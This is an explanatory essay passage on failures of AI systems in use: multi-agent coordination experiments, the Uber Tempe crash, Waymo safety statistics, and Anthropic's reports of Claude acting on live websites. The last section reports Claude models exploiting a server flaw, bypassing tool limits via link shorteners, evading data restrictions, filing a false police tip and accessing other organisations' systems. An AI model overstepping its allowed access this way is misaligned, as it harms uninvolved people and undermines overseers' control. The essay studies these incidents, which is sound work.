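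People can also adopt a model's mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a test in which 46 physicians each judged 16 skin questions with a model's help, without being warned that some of the answers or citations were wrong. The physicians became more accurate overall, but some relied on answers they should have rejected.

People and models together have been more accurate than either alone when researchers pooled their separate judgements by calculation. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and models were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and models made systematically different mistakes. Knight and Leveson's student programs gained less from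 voting because they shared so many mistakes.

*Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* reports a similar but less certain gain. The researchers averaged a model's estimate and a senior clinician's confidence. The average was right in 98.1 per cent of cases, compared with 96.8 per cent for the clinicians and 97 per cent for the model. The test had only 100 cases, and the three figures do not all come from the same images, so the advantage could easily be due to chance.

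### Two agents editing the same program

Language models increasingly work as *agents*, which choose and carry out actions such as editing files or sending requests. When a group consists only of agents, researchers can't blame a human participant for a bad exchange, and they can rerun the exchange with one thing changed.

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, built 155 pairs of programming requests. In some pairs, the requested changes conflict. For example, one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, another wants the option to reverse the order, and both changes affect the same line. In other pairs, the pieces of code must fit together. The researchers gave both requests to one agent, then gave one request each to two agents and merged their work. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8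 satisfied both requests on the 85 pairs it attempted.

| Arrangement | Colliding requests | Requests that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, exchanging messages | 20% | 63% |
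| The same, with each agent also given the other's request | 56% | 83% |

Three other models showed the same drop. The single agent is a control for ability and shows that the model could usually do both jobs. The last row shows that most of the loss came from agents not having each other's requests, and that a message channel alone did little to help them learn what those requests were.

Mediratta and colleagues also ran each agent's own tests on its half of the work. In 58 per cent of the failures on colliding requests, both halves passed but no way of merging them worked, so the failure came from coordination between the agents. In the other 42 per cent, at least one agent's half failed its own tests. Letting agents that worked at the same time check their work against their own tests raised joint success only to 38 per cent, while a single agent with all the tests reached 98 per cent.

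Nearly all the failures with two good halves involved a merge conflict, in which the merging tool stops because two edits clash. Conflicts take time to fix but are fairly safe, because somebody will notice them. The failures on requests that had to fit together are more worrying. In 53 per cent of them, the halves merged without a conflict but didn't match, as when one agent's function returned a list and the other's code expected a dictionary.

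*CooperBench* (2026) tested pairs of agents on over 600 tasks in which each agent added a different feature to the same program. Their success rates were on average 30 per cent lower than when one agent added both features. This figure doesn't show how often such failures happen in ordinary programming, because the researchers kept only pairs of features that would clash or depend on each other.

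Sometimes a system fails because no component is responsible for a necessary decision. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), eight agents each did one step of a calculation. All ten runs failed because the agents never agreed whether to round at every step or only at the end. (Rounding 1.4 and 1.4 before adding them gives 2, while rounding afterwards gives 3.) The agents discussed rounding in every run, but none had the job of choosing a rule. Each step was reasonable on its own. The flaw was in the requirements, which lacked a rounding rule, like the sentence that never reached the Mars Polar Lander's programmers.

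### Agents sharing a limited resource

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave sixteen agents one job each to complete on either of two simulated servers before a deadline. Server A broke down, then recovered and could process six jobs a round. Server B could process two a round throughout. The official status report still listed A as unavailable after it recovered.

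In one experiment, the researchers fixed the early rounds so that nine jobs remained for the last round. Some groups then saw a true record of a job that had just succeeded on server A. Among agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 that knew a recovery was possible, the record reduced missed deadlines from 29.7 to 18.8 per cent. But in all 24 of these groups, all nine agents chose A, which processed six jobs while B stood idle. The two servers together could have processed eight. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 7/9, the group would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

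Each agent acted sensibly on correct evidence. A was working, and no agent knew how many others were still waiting. The agents also had identical instructions and information, so they tended to make the same choice, much as three sensors on one power supply tend to fail together.

Another experiment comes close to proving that the loss arose from how the agents' choices combined. Ezaki and colleagues gave every agent a number without explaining what it was for. In some groups all the agents had the same number, and in others the numbers differed. Across all groups, each number appeared equally often. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agents chose A about as often overall in both conditions, but groups with different numbers spread out their requests and completed more jobs. Testing agents individually would have shown almost no difference between the conditions.

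The *dining philosophers* puzzle, a standard computer science problem, produces a similar clash. Five people sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everybody picks up the left fork at once, nobody can eat. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had five copies of a model play this game, with 20 or 30 runs for each of five models. When all the agents acted at once, they became stuck in 25 per cent of runs with GPT-5.2 and up to 90 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents choosing at random became stuck in 13 per cent.

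Three changes to the setup cut Gemini's rate to 10 per cent or less without changing the model. The rate fell to zero when the instructions told even-numbered agents to reach right first and odd-numbered agents to reach left first. It also fell to zero when the agents could exchange three rounds of messages before acting, though a single round barely lowered it. With ten agents instead of five, the rate was 10 per cent.

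Some of the trouble came from the models rather than the exchange. When agents took turns, most models never became stuck, but Claude Opus 4.5 did in 60 per cent of runs because its agents kept waiting when they could have acted. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), a follow-up of 630 runs, also reports a model that avoided getting stuck but never ate a meal. It still scored 0.827 on the reward scale, which included a bonus for not getting stuck.

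Making agents different does not always help. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that a mixture of models overloaded a shared resource more often when capacity was scarce, but that overload was close to zero when capacity was plentiful.

### Whether the agents were good enough alone

The source of the loss is harder to find when nobody has tested the agents separately. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model each manage a household that drew on a shared energy reserve for 24 rounds. They told each agent to keep its household supplied throughout the run. They ran this 180 times with three model families, mostly changing only how fast the reserve refilled.

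The households need 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full, but in the hardest condition it regains at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours a round even then. If the households take the full 11, the level drops, and by the time the reserve is a quarter full it regains only about 6.9. The agents could have avoided this by using less or contributing more of their own surplus.

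In the control condition, where the reserve refilled quickly, no group drew it down too far. In the hardest condition, the reserve averaged 39 to 58 per cent below the level at which it refills fastest, depending on the model. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that one planner acting for everybody could have sustained the reserve, so the loss was avoidable.

They describe this as individually harmless actions adding up to harm. But they also calculated that selfish households would sustain the reserve too if they gave reasonable weight to their own future supply. The agents behaved as if they cared much less about later rounds than they had been instructed to. It would be more accurate to call this partly a failure of each agent at its own task, which a test of single agents managing a private reserve might have revealed.

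De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They repeatedly told one of 50 agents what the others thought and asked which opinion it supported. The chance that an agent picks the first opinion closely follows

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here *m* runs from −1, when all agents hold the second opinion, to +1, when all hold the first. The model's own preference is *h*, and β measures its tendency to follow the majority. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, for example, an agent picks the first opinion 60 per cent of the time when the group is evenly split, but only about 6 per cent of the time when nine in ten of the others hold the second. A group that starts with such a majority can keep it indefinitely, even though every member prefers the first opinion. With one model, Gemma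 3 27B, this was possible for more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs.

The experiment shows clearly that a group's behaviour can't be inferred from its members' preferences. It is weaker evidence about safety, because "aligned" here means only holding the opinion that a balanced group would reach, and some of the pairs concern political questions with no agreed right answer. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, but accepts that none of the studies it cites for this shows that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

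### What laboratory tasks leave out

Groups of agents in laboratory experiments lack many of the protections that real systems have. Software teams usually test merged code before using it, and data centres use dispatchers to spread jobs across servers. Ezaki's agents had no dispatcher and could not communicate with one another. Most of these experiments also used copies of a single model, which are more likely to make identical choices than a mix of models.

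Other omissions could make these systems look safer in the laboratory than they are in use. The worst outcome in any of these experiments was a wrong answer, a stuck game or an empty simulated reserve, so they measure how often a system misses its goal but not how often anyone gets hurt. The experiments also last only minutes or hours, while people who use a system for months may learn its weaknesses or stop checking its answers.

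Bean and colleagues' participants were not ill, and they had a written description of the symptoms they were to report. Someone with a sudden, severe headache has to decide without a script which details matter, and might describe them worse. That person would also have a much stronger reason to keep asking questions than a participant paid £2.25.

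## Records of learned systems in use

Nobody could get hurt in the experiments with chatbots and groups of agents, but companies also run learned systems on public roads and live websites, where mistakes affect people who never agreed to take part in a test. Understanding these mistakes requires both investigations, which can explain how one happened, and counts, which can establish how often they happen.

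### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing in the dark, under street lights, where there was no crosswalk. An Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to be ready to take over.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's own data. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was over 100 metres away and travelling at 44 miles per hour. That is nearly twice the distance an alert driver would have needed to stop. But the software kept changing its classification of her:

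| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
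| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily towards the car's lane as a new object. When a label lasted long enough for a history to build up again, the goal made the prediction wrong, because the software expected vehicles and bicycles to travel along their lane. It gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that they would cross if it kept labelling them as pedestrians, but it never labelled the woman as one.

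The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for harder braking than the system's limits allowed. The software then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software was supposed to check the danger and look for another route, or the employee was supposed to take over, but the system was not designed to warn her that the delay had begun.

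When it ended, the software determined that braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision. It sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make an impact less severe. The employee turned the wheel a fiftieth of a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The employee had spent 34 per cent of the drive looking down towards where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times, and looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its test drivers among the contributing factors.

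### Separating the model's errors from the design

The learned part of the system assigned the wrong labels. Uber's engineers had decided how the rest of the car would respond to such errors, and some of those decisions mattered far more than others.

Removing only the one-second delay would have changed little. Uber's limits allowed braking to increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, to a maximum of 7. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began. Braking at once within those limits would have slowed it only to about 35 miles per hour at impact. Applying the maximum braking immediately would have slowed it to under 20.

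Better prediction of her path would have helped much more. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. Braking from that point would have stopped it in about 42 metres, even with the slow build-up. Although the label was wrong or at least incomplete, the car could have stopped in time if the software had kept her earlier positions and calculated that she was moving sideways.

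The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems' radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes could not give priority to one set of commands over another. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, so the true benefit was probably smaller. The simulation is still strong evidence that an ordinary safeguard could have made up for the errors.

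Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a crash. Uber also left Volvo's braking on. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. That claim doesn't separate the benefit of better labels from that of better design.

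The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Under Leveson's definition, it is hard to decide whether the labelling software failed without knowing how often Uber required it to be right. The employee broke her instructions, so the crash is not a clear example of an accident in which every component met its specification. But the design depended on an attentive person and did little to keep her attentive or tell her when she was needed. The NTSB similarly reasoned that, because everyone expected a system under development to make mistakes, the danger depended on the protections around it.

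### Waymo's crash rate

Measuring how safe a type of car is requires counting its crashes and dividing by the distance driven, because one death is not enough evidence. This rate reflects the whole system, including detectors, maps, planning software, brakes and remote staff, as well as the effect of other people's behaviour. It therefore avoids the main weakness of an accuracy figure, which covers one component under test conditions.

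Waymo publishes the largest record of this kind. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82 per cent fewer, or about 182 crashes instead of an estimated 1,023.

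Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that American regulators require and the human ones from police records. It adjusts the human figures in two main ways:

- It counts more crashes than the police recorded, because an estimated 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported.
- It weights the parts of each city by how much its cars drive there, because some streets are more dangerous than others.

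The adjustment for unreported crashes widens the gap between the human rate and Waymo's, but even without it the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would be 74 per cent lower. Waymo had no estimate of how many human crashes with an inflated airbag go unreported, so it left that figure unadjusted, and its cars still had 82 per cent fewer such crashes.

San Francisco has a large influence on the average. Waymo drove 30 per cent of its miles there, but the city accounts for 54 per cent of the crashes expected of human drivers because its estimated human crash rate is so high, at 6.71. If that rate were 2.49, the estimate for Los Angeles, Waymo's overall advantage would be 73 per cent. Only a much larger error in the human figures would make the advantage disappear.

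Serious injuries are harder to compare because they are rarer. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or about three instead of 58. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent.

The comparison is with an average of human drivers that includes drunk, tired and very old ones, so a sober, attentive driver in a new car would presumably do better than 3.77. The method also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records of human crashes don't count untouched vehicles either. This is fair, but it would exclude a collision between two other drivers swerving around a stopped robotaxi, which is the kind of accident that arises from interactions.

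Outside researchers have also found a safety advantage for Waymo. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, that compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with roughly 222 billion human miles in the same four places. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, although its rate in Austin was higher. Waymo opened its public service in Austin only in 2025, so that figure probably rests on few miles.

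The 68 per cent figure doesn't contradict Waymo's 82 per cent, because the study covered an earlier period and included crashes without injuries. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's research has been peer reviewed and that part of it was done with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Analysts it cites point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

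### The freeway suspension

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another incident, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter describes a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back traffic (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

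The department called the driving an imminent hazard to public safety. It noted that cars had continued to enter construction zones after similar incidents on 18 May, despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's attempts to correct the problem. The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped its freeway rides everywhere while it reviewed their performance. The other areas with freeway service were Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

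The suspension and the 82 per cent figure concern mostly different events. Waymo's figures for human drivers exclude freeways, so the comparison does not cover the roads where the trouble happened. It also counts only crashes, which Leveson would call accidents, so it leaves out a car that drives into a closure without hitting anyone. The department was responding to that kind of event, which she would call a hazard.

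Including the closures in the comparison might change the average very little. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 passes through a closure, and that Waymo's cars cause 2,000 injury crashes per million miles there, over 500 times the human average for all streets. They would have driven about 2,700 miles in closures and had five or six more crashes. The total would rise from 182 to about 187, and the reduction would still round to 82 per cent, even though the cars would be extremely dangerous to workers inside the closures.

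Software makes this kind of concentrated danger more likely. Different human drivers make different mistakes, but the cars in a fleet run much the same program, so if one misreads a closure, others are likely to do the same. One correction can reach every car, but the failures after May suggest that finding the right correction is harder than distributing it. It is also unclear from the number of incursions whether the cars failed to detect the barriers or detected them and planned a way through, and those problems need different corrections.

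Waymo has corrected other specific behaviours through recalls, which for software usually mean an update. In May 2025 it announced a recall of about 1,200 cars because some had run into chains and gates. That December it recalled about 3,000 because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Neither problem was visible in the average injury rate. Encounters with school buses are a small part of a car's daily driving, and most of the time no child is stepping out from behind the bus.

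### Disasters too rare to count

A crash rate gives the least information about the events that people fear most. If something has never happened in *n* miles, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per mile, because at that rate there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none (e⁻³ is about 0.05). For Waymo's 271.3 million miles, that is one event every 90 million miles. Waymo now adds about 50 million miles a quarter, so on this record, a kind of disaster that has never happened could still occur about twice a year.

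Uber had much weaker evidence of safety. Before the crash in Tempe, its cars had driven the same test route about 50,000 times. If each trip covered the whole 11.2-mile loop, that makes 560,000 miles, and driving that far without a death rules out only death rates higher than about one per 190,000 miles. The rate for American drivers at the time was roughly one death per 90 million miles.

Uber's earlier incidents would not have pointed to the danger either. Its records contain 37 between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. The test car hit a bent post in one and a parked car in another, and a passer-by vandalised it in the other two. An analyst who studied these incidents would have worried about rear-end collisions. Someone who read the design and asked what the car would do if a person crossed away from a crosswalk could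 have found the flaw without any crash data.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude, acting on the internet, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction on data, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of one of its tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies.

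The best-documented case happened on 18 July. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in its tip form. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (Prokerala, 2026) quotes the model as claiming to recall "someone matching the description in the area". The model left the name and contact fields blank.

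Four things had to combine for the false tip to reach the police and stay there unexplained:

- The model treated a murder inquiry as a suitable place for a made-up example.
- The test chose pages at random, with no check on what a submission would do.
- The page was live, so the form went to real people.
- Monitoring did not catch the submission in time for a prompt warning. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later.

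The model arguably followed its instructions, since submitting a form is a natural task to choose on a page that contains one. A careful person with the same instructions would have chosen another task or stopped before submitting the form. Better judgement in the model would have prevented the tip, and so would a saved copy of the page, which would work even when the model's judgement was bad. Anderson also mentions a government website where a model submitted forms instead of stopping before that step, which looks more like a failure of the model.

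Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. This makes the evaluations somewhat less realistic, since saved pages don't behave exactly like live ones, but the protection doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than four incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. In Leveson's control model, the Claude models were controllers with a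 wrong picture of the process they were acting on, much as the gas heater's board had a wrong record of its flame. That doesn't excuse everything the models did, and Anthropic examined their conduct as well as the configuration.

Counting such events is much harder than counting crashes. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the written records of what the models did, but left out a set that contained the fourth incident. Its second search covered about 481 million. A filter picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

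Finding all four again is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. Four in 481 million is also not a useful rate, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had no chance to cause this kind of harm. A more useful rate would divide the number of incidents by the number of occasions when a model could have reached a real system, as Waymo divides by miles.

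A robotaxi crash usually leaves damage, witnesses and a report that the company must file by law. When a language model sends an anonymous tip, the officer who reads it sees only a few vague sentences and cannot tell that a model wrote them. If the developer's own search misses the event, it will probably never be counted, and nobody will look for its cause.
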